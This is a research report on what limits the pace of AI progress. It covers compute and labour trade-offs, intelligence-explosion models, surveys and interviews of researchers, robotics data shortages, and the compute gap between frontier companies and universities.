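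An explosion in this model requires AI to take over new tasks quickly and to use less compute on tasks it can already do. Without the efficiency gains, companies would spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the returns on each kind of progress, where a value above 1 means that the progress speeds itself up. The estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but both have wide uncertainty ranges that extend below 1.

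Tadepalli's simulations produced an explosion 49% of the time. Tadepalli deliberately left compute for experiments and training out of the model, so the 49% estimate assumes that this compute never runs short. Including compute limits would presumably lower the estimate.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way partial automation could produce less progress than expected. AI may improve only some of the algorithms in a training process, and some of those have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed. Progress would then come in spurts that end when the parts AI can't improve come to account for most of the compute.

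A shortage of data could limit what an intelligence explosion achieves, even if it didn't prevent one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* projects that, on current trends, there will be too little new internet data after 2028 to keep AI improving even at today's pace. Developers have partly escaped this limit in mathematics and coding by using reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Much AI research suits the same approach, since a program can change a training recipe and measure the result. Biology often doesn't, because its feedback comes from slow, expensive experiments.

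Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate while a lack of data holds back the broad ones. For example, an AI system might become very good at making AI training cheaper without getting much better at running a factory.

### What researchers told interviewers

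Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each working 30 times as fast as the original, which would provide 900 times the labour. In this scenario, the copies ran on separate chips, and compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

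Most of the five named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. But the five gave widely different estimates of how much faster AI would progress.

| Researcher | Progress at the usual pace, and time needed in the scenario | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 30 years in 10 | 1.5x to 3x |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3x |
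| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20x |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10x at first, about 3x over the longer period |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3x at first, 5x to 10x over the longer period |

In the earlier formula, with a = 0.5, 900 times the labour and no extra compute, a speed-up of 3 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6 and a speed-up of 20 to about 0.93. On these assumptions, even the most optimistic of the five estimates implies that labour and compute are complements, though the limit on the speed-up would be far above 20.

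The translation from speed-up to elasticity is rough because it ignores duplicated work. If duplication made 900 times the labour only as useful as 30 times the labour, a tenfold speed-up would imply an elasticity of nearly 2.

Much of the disagreement was about how wasteful present experiments are. Estimates of the possible gain ranged from 5% to fivefold for eliminating bugs, and from 5% to tenfold for running experiments at smaller scales. One researcher warned that some techniques work only on larger models. Another said that fine-tuning, or adapting a finished model to a particular use, is limited more by talent than by compute, so it would benefit a good deal from extra labour. A researcher who brought up robotics thought the best use of so much labour might be to build laboratories that give faster physical feedback.

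Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers and engineers for about an hour each. Four had helped to develop large language models at frontier companies or on leading open projects. The interviews mainly covered which tasks AI would automate over the next five years. All eight expected engineering work, such as coding and debugging, to be automated first. Two expected AI agents to carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help.

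Three of Owen's participants were worried about the compute needed to run the AI researchers themselves, which they saw as a practical obstacle. If agents needed a lot of compute, companies might prefer to use it for experiments and larger models. Forethought's scenario excluded this problem by giving the copies their own chips, and its interviewees had a different concern about compute.

Both groups were very small, and both interviewers found participants partly through professional contacts. Forethought thinks its five participants best represent researchers who expect fast progress, which makes their emphasis on compute more notable. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers a larger set of 25 interviews and records compute as a possible limit in 11 of them and data in five.

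### AI agents at work in 2026

These interviewees were all imagining agents that hardly existed in 2024. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that its AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

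These results suggest that AI research labour is growing quickly but isn't yet abundant in every kind of work. They fit Tadepalli's account, in which the tasks that still need people matter more as AI takes over the others. AI systems that succeed in tests also don't always make everyday work faster.

Owen's participants pointed out that AI agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI has so far judged this use of chips worthwhile. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though they think that share probably remained small.

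Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated whether the acceleration of AI progress was already self-sustaining. By their calculation, it would be if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude after a rise of 16 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true gain per point was probably further below the threshold, but it seems to be rising.

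AI could speed up research by getting more out of each experiment, as well as by adding labour. According to Forethought's summary of its interviews, AI systems could watch every experiment constantly, stop some early and design each one as well as people design their best ones. The interviewees disagreed about how much better design would help. One expected it to speed up experiments by 10% to 15%, while another expected them to finish two to five times as fast.

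One interviewee's gut reaction was that choosing experiments almost optimally "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Some evidence suggests that AI now chooses better than people more often than not. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But a win rate doesn't show how much compute the better decisions would save.

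Better choices act like extra compute, the input that matters most when the elasticity is low. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5 and 100 times the labour, output would rise from 2 to 9.5 if better choices made each unit of compute five times as productive. Adding more labour instead could not raise output above 2.

Better choice of experiments also bears on Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate. Their frontier-experiment model includes a term for how much researchers can learn from experiments smaller than a frontier run. This term has no effect on whether an explosion is possible if it stays fixed, but if AI systems keep raising it, a company can learn more and more from the same chips, which eases the shortage of experiments. Such gains would still have limits, because the flaws in some ideas show up only in large runs, and a frontier training run can take three months or more however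 well chosen it is.

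## How views differ between subfields

The worry that researchers will run out of chips for experiments comes mostly from people who build language models. Researchers who work on robot arms or proteins, where data is much harder to get, would probably name a different bottleneck. There is little survey evidence for this, and much more of the evidence consists of arguments, especially from a few prominent roboticists who disagree about how to deal with a lack of data.

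### Five groups in one survey

CSET's 2022 survey is the broadest source because Gelles and colleagues asked about compute, data and people and also recorded respondents' fields. The 533 respondents could choose more than one field: 151 chose computer vision, 143 natural language processing (NLP), 80 reinforcement learning, 72 robotics and 160 other fields.

The paper's main findings include no differences between these five groups. Gelles and colleagues list language modellers, heavy compute users, start-up employees and academics who rely only on cloud computing among the groups with distinctive needs or preferences, but say the samples were too small for strong conclusions about any of them. The 143 NLP researchers aren't a suitable proxy for the language modellers, since NLP is a wider field.

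Even the five larger groups are so small that the survey could miss real differences between them. About a fifth of all respondents said they would spend a doubled budget on compute first. Suppose the true shares were 15% among roboticists and 25% among NLP researchers. With 72 roboticists and 143 NLP researchers responding, the measured gap would have to reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the survey would miss the true difference more often than not. Comparing every pair of the five groups takes ten tests, and the standard correction for multiple tests would raise the threshold to about 16 points.

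A difference between robotics and NLP researchers could also come from whether they work in academia or industry. Robotics and reinforcement learning were more common among the academic respondents, and many of the industry respondents worked in NLP. CSET published its questionnaire and analysis code, but research ethics restrictions kept it from publishing individual answers, so outsiders can't separate the effect of subfield from that of employer.

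Records of AI models show a clearer contrast between subfields. For a 2023 CSET webinar, *How Important is Compute to the Future of AI*, Musser sorted about 160 notable models into tiers by the compute they used, and the top tier consisted overwhelmingly of language models. Musser also said that compute needs vary a great deal between subfields that use deep learning, and also between projects within each subfield.

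The subfield that uses the most compute has changed over time. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) reports that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet did in 2012. Over those eight years, the largest models shifted from computer vision to reinforcement learning and then to language. Similar shifts may have made CSET's subfield data, now four years old, out of date.

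### Where the text already exists

A typical language researcher has far more text than their chips can process, and access to chips is very uneven. In the 2021 survey by Lee and colleagues, over 90% of the NLP researchers had access to less than 10% of the total GPU power. Lee and colleagues also cite earlier work that trained the language model BERT in 24 hours on eight GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. Training Olmo 3's largest reasoning model took about 7,000 times as many GPU-hours, on faster chips. An average for "NLP researchers" therefore covers people with very different computing needs.

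Compute may also limit careers in this area. Hao and colleagues found that papers on foundation models were accepted and cited more often when their authors had access to more GPUs, though they caution that reputation, networks and other institutional resources probably explain some of this. Still, a researcher who believes that reviewers reward large experiments has a reason to call compute the bottleneck, even if a small experiment would be enough to test the idea.

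In some kinds of reinforcement learning, researchers can use compute to generate data directly, as when a Go program plays against itself. They can't do this for most things that people want robots or scientific models to learn about.

### Languages and sciences with little data

Languages with few speakers online have much less text, and buying chips doesn't produce more. Most of the world's languages have less than 100 million tokens of text online, the limit Stern and colleagues set for their models.

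The rewriting technique that Roberts and colleagues used to stretch a small supply of text is harder to apply here because it needs a model that already writes the language well, and the shortage of text is the main reason no such model exists. Developers can train one model on many languages so that some of what it learns from English carries over, or they can translate English text. Translation can supply facts and arguments, but few of the expressions and subjects that come up only when native speakers write for one another. Checking the results also takes people who know the language, so making up for the shortage of data depends partly on talent.

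None of CSET's five groups is made up only of researchers who work on these languages, so how those researchers rank compute and data is a guess, though probably a safe one. One survey respondent suggested that the government invest in "'small-data' algorithms that may have better utilization across the world".

In biology, a single data point can require a laboratory experiment. If making and testing one protein variant cost $50, a million examples would cost $50 million, about 18 times the $2.75 million estimated for training Olmo 3's reasoning model. A million examples is tiny by the standards of language modelling. In July 2026, an AIhub item about a new method for generating protein datasets noted that the right training data is hard to obtain in some areas of protein engineering. If such methods make each measurement much cheaper, compute could become the limit in those areas too.

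Researchers often can't use the medical data that exists. In the webinar, Musser gave the example of an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard research dataset with 1,000 categories. Improving such a classifier is a research achievement, but the categories are wrong for diagnosing disease, and a diagnostic tool needs carefully chosen medical data. Musser wanted government agencies to pool the datasets that only they can assemble, and to set levels of access based on how sensitive the data was. A survey respondent quoted by Gelles and colleagues wanted both better privacy laws and much more personal data for researchers, which are hard to achieve together.

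*Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity*, a 2025 doctoral thesis, distinguishes two kinds of data shortage. Data is scarce when there are too few recordings, as with rehabilitation robots, where sessions are hard to schedule. It is sparse when most of a recording is empty or irrelevant, as with robots that learn through touch. More sessions would solve scarcity, but sparsity also requires a better way to represent the sensor data.

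### The 100,000-year gap

Robotics has the most developed argument about data. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, quantified the shortage in an August 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings.

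The first number is about the right size. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 13 trillion words in 100,000 years. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take the same reader roughly 34,000 years. A different measure gives a similar gap. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that OXE, a leading collection of robot data, has about 1/200,000 as many tokens as the text collections behind large language models. (A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements.)

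Much of the existing data is also hard to use. Robots have different bodies, and *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) notes that no single format records their actions while keeping the physical meaning. Recordings of human operators include their hesitations, clumsy movements and failures. Rare accidents are especially difficult to collect, though robots most need them to learn how to recover. *Bayesian Inverse Physics for Neuro-Symbolic Robot Learning* (2025) adds that common datasets leave out torque, which robots need for tasks that depend on feeling force.

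Goldberg considers three ways to get more data:

- **Teleoperation.** A person steers the robot through a task such as folding a towel, over and over, while the computer records every joint. The recordings are accurate, but eight hours of work gives only eight hours of data.
- **Simulation.** This works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. It is unreliable for handling objects because grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction from microscopic surface details. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.
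- **Internet video.** YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, including plenty of cooking and laundry. But computers can't yet recover exact finger movements in three dimensions from a flat picture.

Robotics researchers can use compute to generate training data in simulation. This largely makes up for a lack of recorded data when a robot is learning to walk, but it works much less well when the robot is learning to use its hands. Researchers who work on walking robots may therefore reasonably worry more about compute than those who work on robot hands.

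Goldberg also warned that, at current rates, collecting a ChatGPT-sized dataset to train a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years. The figure illustrates the size of the gap, but it is a poor forecast because collection is speeding up. Scale AI, a company that sells training data, collected more than 100,000 hours of robot data in a single year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. That equals about 11 years of continuous recording. At that fixed rate, filling the gap would take nearly 9,000 years, but if the amount collected doubled every year, it would take about 13. Nobody knows whether collection can keep doubling for that long, since each hour of data requires a person or a working robot.

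Hours are also a crude measure of data because they don't reflect its variety. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years as its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. That is far more than the one-year dataset in Goldberg's comparison, but nobody expects it to produce a robot that can cook, because the recordings all show much the same task. A general-purpose robot might need much less than 100,000 years of data if the data is well chosen, or it might need more. Goldberg expects it to need more because he thinks moving in the physical world is harder than writing.

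People learn to use their hands within a few years, as Sutskever's point about learning to drive suggests. The 100,000-year figure therefore describes what robots might need with present learning methods. A better method could shrink the gap without anyone recording more demonstrations.

### More data or better models

Goldberg doesn't dispute Sutton's Bitter Lesson and accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but worries that investors may lose patience first. Goldberg therefore proposes combining learning with "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning step-by-step methods based on geometry and physics, which engineers can test one module at a time. A company would use this combination to build a robot reliable enough to sell, then use the data the robot collects while earning money to improve it and teach it related skills.

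Goldberg's examples are Ambi, whose robots went from sorting packages to stacking them, and the driverless taxi company Waymo. Both use remote human operators when the machines get stuck. In these two businesses, at least, working robots can pay for their own data collection. It is less clear that robots could get from packages to housework by learning one related skill after another. Goldberg also has a financial interest in Ambi and only second-hand knowledge that Waymo combines the methods in this way.

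Thousands of industrial robots work around the clock, but companies save little of what the robots record, partly because a robot that makes the same weld all day produces repetitive data. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a review of research on industrial robots, describes the field as short of data, with specialised datasets that are often too small to support firm conclusions.

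In May 2025, six leading roboticists at the field's largest research conference debated whether data would "solve" robotics. *Science Robotics* published the exchange as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). Daniela Rus argued that physics gives clean models only in controlled settings and that robots need experience to work outside them, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Her team records volunteers' movements, gaze and fingertip pressure as they cook, partly to capture the rare slips that a programmer wouldn't think of.

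Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the number of demonstrations grew across several tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that programmers used to have to code by hand. This is the most direct evidence the data side offered, because it links an improvement to more data. But people who believe in the method chose this example, and a video of the robot slicing an apple doesn't show how often it failed.

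On the other side, Leslie Kaelbling warned of systems that work until they suddenly fail, which matters when a robot is near people. Aude Billard thought that collecting more data was wasteful unless each new example added information. Frank Park wanted to build in known principles of motion and force, and pointed out that a robot that handles 99% of situations can still cause a disaster in the other 1%. Reliability is a strong argument for built-in models in surgery or driving, but a much weaker one in folding laundry, where a failure wastes only a few seconds.

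Nearly everyone in the debate accepted that good recordings of robots are scarce. They disagreed about whether to collect many more or to build in enough knowledge that robots need fewer. These approaches are compatible, and an audience member pointed out that a simulator is a model that produces data. *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (Grassmann, 2025) reports that the organisers assigned the speakers to their sides. All six personally favoured some mixture, so the split of three for data and three for models does not reflect their own views.

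One reply from the data side is that Goldberg underestimates how much easier data collection has become. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a blog post by a roboticist who used to favour planning and modular methods, credits two inventions. ALOHA is a set of cheap arms for teleoperation, and a mobile version with four arms costs a bit over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost. UMI lets people record demonstrations with a hand-held tool instead of a robot. On this account, the bottleneck was partly the price of equipment, and many more laboratories and start-ups could collect data once it fell. The post also concedes that human demonstrations will run out eventually and that robots will have to improve through their own practice.

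In *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg told The Robot Report that most roboticists still believe in traditional engineering, while the new camp has more money and many younger researchers. This is one person's impression. It may be true, but Goldberg cited no survey, and CSET's questions about resources don't cover it.

### Robots in 2026

Goldberg still stressed the shortage of data for dexterous work in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, January 2026). In the earlier interview, Goldberg had said that no robot could pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb, and that humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive even within ten years.

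Robots have become much more capable since then. In July, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 could control a humanoid's whole body, though its dexterity still lagged, according to *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026). On 10 November the company announced a successor, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) described as the company's most capable vision-language-action model.

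DeepMind tested the new model on more than 200 real tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, reports that success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the previous baseline, depending on task type, and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. A 100% rise could be from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%, so these figures show rapid improvement but not how reliable the robots are.

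The company also ran a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, and succeeded 96% of the time. One DeepMind model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. 凤凰网 reports that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the speed of the line. If the 96% is per bracket and the robot handles one a minute, it would fail two or three times an hour. A factory might accept that with a person nearby, much as Ambi's customers accept a few dropped packages an hour.

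These results count against the more pessimistic predictions about dexterity, since tying a bow requires precise contact with something soft. They also favor the data side, because a learned model controlled the hands. But the factory trial fits Goldberg's advice as well, because the robot did one narrow, useful job in a controlled place, where it could collect more data as it worked.

A success rate alone doesn't show whether more recordings or better methods made the difference. The number of demonstrations a robot needs to learn a new task would be more informative. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) reports that DeepMind designed the model partly to learn faster. If the number of demonstrations needed falls quickly, robots could become generally useful long before anyone has recorded 100,000 years of data.

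## How views differ between frontier companies and universities

Researchers' views on whether AI systems could take over AI research may depend more on their employer than on their subfield. In interviews from 2025, people at frontier companies mostly expected steady improvement of present methods to be enough, while academics more often thought that something important was missing. Frontier companies also have far more compute than universities, but there is little evidence that this explains the difference in views.

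### Twenty-five interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews, in which compute came up as a possible limit 11 times and data five times. The interviewers invited 182 researchers, and the 25 who agreed talked for 40 to 60 minutes in August or September 2025. Seven were found through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops on subjects such as AI agents for science, and ten through professional contacts and earlier participants' recommendations. The interviewers had asked those earlier participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

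Seven participants worked at frontier companies, which the study defines as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Four others had left such companies. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students. The remaining five participants worked for other companies or nonprofits.

Most of these routes reach people already interested in the subject. An academic who publishes on self-improving AI is probably more open to the idea than the average professor, so the real divide may be wider than it appears in the interviews. Some of the professional contacts also came through a training programme for AI safety researchers, which may help explain why 20 of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

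Severin Field developed the categories for the answers while reading the transcripts, and no one else coded the answers independently. The team used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants by overall position, giving it one anonymised transcript at a time and allowing "unsure" as an answer. The broad pattern is probably real, but a difference of one or two people between groups is not meaningful.

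The counts for compute and data show how many interviews touched on each limit, so a passing remark counts as much as a firm conviction. Field and colleagues don't break the counts down by employer either, so it's unclear whether company researchers mentioned compute more often than academics did. Some participants who discussed a compute limit meant an engineering problem that more chips would solve, while others meant a physical barrier to explosive growth.

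Participants mentioned ideas more often than compute or data. Fifteen of them, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having good ideas to be harder to automate. Two of the fifteen thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already produce many ideas. A doctoral student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Models tend to learn what is typical in their data, and even people with decades of experience struggle to recognise the few ideas that matter.

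### A clear path or a missing concept

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research. One said that a model that was very good at coding would already be most of the way to being good at machine-learning research, and would then become superhuman at it. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that would require new concepts to overcome. Former company employees had mixed views.

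The groups' views overlapped, though. A professor gave one of the clearest statements of the optimistic view, describing much of AI research as an enormous search through settings and design choices. The professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. A company researcher rejected the idea that self-improvement is all-or-nothing and expected gradual change.

Doubts about explosive growth were also common outside universities. Participants expressed scepticism on technical grounds in sixteen transcripts, and only nine participants were academics, so at least seven of the sceptics worked elsewhere. Only five participants came from nonprofits or non-frontier companies, so at least two sceptics were current or former employees of frontier companies.

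### Four explanations

One of several explanations participants gave for the divide was that people inside the companies have seen the progress themselves. A former employee cited "first-person experience of how fast things have gone" and said insiders remember that the objections people raised two and four years earlier turned out to be wrong.

Another explanation was academic culture. A professor said of universities that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A doctoral student said that anyone there who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". This caution is understandable, because AI has a long history of broken promises and peer review rewards finding fault. But it may discourage academics from examining the idea closely. By contrast, every participant at a frontier company reported regular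 internal discussions of it.

The more sceptical participants thought frontier companies had a financial reason to exaggerate what their systems can do, because they answer to investors rather than reviewers. One start-up founder estimated that these companies need to raise another $20 billion every year. But a company researcher thought people in universities avoided the subject partly because they feared losing funding.

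Finally, some participants at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. This sorting could produce a large divide even if nobody changed their mind. Many AI researchers do go into industry, and *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a figure of 70% for new PhDs who go straight there. But if most graduates join companies anyway, joining one is weak evidence of what a person believes. The sorting would have to happen mainly when people choose a frontier company over an ordinary one.

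### How to tell them apart

The best way to separate experience from sorting would be to survey doctoral students before they choose an employer and again two years later. If, for example, 60% of those who later joined frontier companies already saw a clear path, compared with 30% of those who stayed in universities, sorting would account for a gap of 30 percentage points. If the joiners' share then rose to 80% while the others' stayed at 30%, working at the companies would account for another 20 points.

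Even then, the 20 points could come from what employees saw, from the opinions of their new colleagues or from the shares they now owned. Comparing employees with and without access to unreleased models would help test the first explanation. If direct experience matters most, the divide should also narrow when the public gets models as good as those insiders had been using. Academics in 2026 can use far better research agents than anyone could in mid-2025, so repeating the interviews now would help test this prediction.

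The experience gap may not close permanently. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in 2025, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release.

The four former employees are the closest thing to a test of whether direct experience convinced people. If it had, we might expect them to stay convinced after leaving, but their views were mixed. However, doubters may be more likely to leave, and four people are too few to settle the question.

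The company researchers mostly saw a clear path even though participants were anonymous by default and so gained little by promoting their employers. This counts against deliberate salesmanship but doesn't rule out sincere wishful thinking, which rewards for accurate forecasts might reduce. To test the influence of academic culture, researchers could ask academics the same question privately and in front of colleagues. A large difference between the answers would suggest that some of the scepticism reflects social convention.

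Direct experience can also mislead. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argues that it is hard to tell how much AI has accelerated AI research. Agents may do well on textbook problems but be unable to improve the highly optimised algorithms at the frontier. Most benchmarks of AI research also either lack human results for comparison or give only a score after 8 or 40 hours of work.

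OpenAI's own records have a similar problem. The Rundown AI reports that in August, experiments per active experimenter there reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The supply of compute had also grown, so the increase could have come from better agents, more chips or both. Employees who saw research speed up could therefore be wrong about the cause.

### How large the compute gap is

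The gap in compute between companies and universities is much better documented than the gap in opinion. Besiroglu and colleagues studied notable models that ranked in the top quarter for compute among models of their time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams built about 81%.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025, one from academia and five from collaborations between the two. The count comes from a database that Epoch AI curates by hand, so it isn't exhaustive, and building prominent models is a narrow part of research. Universities lead in papers on foundation models, with 4,851 to companies' 1,425, according to Hao and colleagues, who classified papers by the senior author's employer.

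The newest estimates of the companies' hardware come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and are given in "H100-equivalents". To calculate these, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). The frontier companies seldom disclose what chips they have, so most of the estimates are based on electricity capacity, spending and informed guesses.

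| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together that is about 6 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world.

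Few universities have more AI hardware than Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence. Its *Kempner AI Cluster* lists 1,144 chips after an expansion in spring 2026. Even if each counted as a full H100, OpenAI would have had about 1,500 times as much compute. The institute has roughly doubled its chip count since the end of 2023, while OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025.

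UT Austin (2025) announced it was passing 5,000 GPUs, many of them in a new supercomputer called Horizon. If each is worth two H100s, OpenAI's lead shrinks to about 170-fold. But much of this hardware serves the whole country. Stanzione (2026) reports in *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* that the university's computing centre serves about 3,000 projects and 40,000 users a year. Shared equally, 5,000 GPUs would come to fewer than two per project. The same presentation, from May 2026, lists only about 1,000 GPUs, presumably because Horizon wasn't yet running.

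These comparisons overstate the difference in research capacity, because companies also use their chips to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Half of OpenAI's total is still about 760 times the Kempner cluster's capacity in H100-equivalents, using the same generous count.

According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of public-sector AI clusters has grown 1.8-fold a year, while that of private clusters has grown 2.7-fold. The private share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

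Universities also differ greatly from one another in resources. Khandelwal and colleagues heard from a professor at an American liberal arts college that had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four consumer GPUs. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that research spending at the 90th percentile of American doctorate-granting computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. Shared national machines don't fully correct this. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the universities with the most research activity used about three quarters of the computing time on them.

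A US pilot programme supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run the permanent national resource that will succeed it. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $35 million every six hours. The comparison is unfair because the award pays for running a service rather than buying chips, but no plausible correction would make the sums similar.

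More compute doesn't guarantee influential research, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of leading NLP conference papers. But the gap in compute between companies and universities does affect which claims researchers can check. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model that connects images with text. Researchers first credited its success largely to its training objective, which rewards the model for matching each image with its caption. About three years later, controlled experiments showed that the objective had received too much credit. When few people outside companies can afford such experiments, the field may credit the wrong idea for years.

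### Why the 2022 survey found little difference

In CSET's survey, academics and industry researchers reported similar GPU-hours and similar concern about future compute. This is compatible with a difference between frontier companies and universities, mainly because the survey's "industry" group covered all kinds of employers. Suppose 20% of other industry researchers, and all frontier researchers, would spend a doubled budget on compute first. If six of the 120 industry respondents worked at frontier companies, the industry figure would be 24% instead of 20%, a difference too small for the survey to detect.

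The interviews also suggest that the divide is between frontier companies and everyone else. Participants from non-frontier companies and nonprofits mostly saw major obstacles to automated research. Their views were closer to those of the academic sceptics than to those of the frontier employees, though there were only five of them.

The two studies also asked different questions. CSET asked what had held back respondents' own projects, while Field and colleagues asked what obstacles might remain between present AI systems and automated research. A doctoral student with enough chips for a thesis on small models could still believe that language models lack the judgement to choose a good experiment, and a company researcher who waits for chips every week could see no deep obstacle to automation.

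Hardware records from about the time of the survey show how industry and academic researchers could use similar hours of computing but have unequal computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 2,333 papers from a leading 2021 machine-learning conference. Teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did, but only about 30% of these industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics.

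Some of the largest users of compute may not have reported how much they used. Gelles and colleagues note that 18% of industry researchers gave neither the hours nor the cost of their most compute-intensive project, compared with 9% of academics. Some may not have known the figures, and others may have worked on projects their employers wanted to keep secret. The survey also predates most of the growth at frontier companies.

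Respondents knew that academics had less compute than large technology companies. One wrote that academic compute was "multiple orders of magnitude smaller." Academics can believe this and still report that a lack of compute causes little trouble in their own work, particularly if they chose projects that their machines could handle.

### What frontier companies say they lack

People at frontier companies usually name compute first, as most of the five researchers in Forethought's 2024 interviews did. Compute is short even at a company with more than a million H100-equivalents, because researchers share them with paying customers, large training runs and AI agents. In ten of the 2025 interviews, participants said limited compute was a reason for companies to keep their best research models internal, since chips that serve the public can't be used for research. One former employee guessed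 that $100,000 of compute might produce research worth $1 million in salaries.

That trade-off is now part of daily work. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of compute a day to run AI agents, which would be more than $150,000 over 250 working days.

Data comes up less often. One company researcher in the 2025 interviews saw no limit to self-improvement "other than maybe data". Some leading researchers have said publicly that the supply of high-quality human text for training has already run out. Stanford HAI reports this "peak data" claim alongside a projection from Epoch AI that the supply will run out between 2026 and 2032, depending on the assumptions.

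A third shortage is skilled people's attention. One company researcher called human time a "very key constraint on progress" that would disappear once models could judge their own answers well enough. A year later, according to The Rundown AI, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

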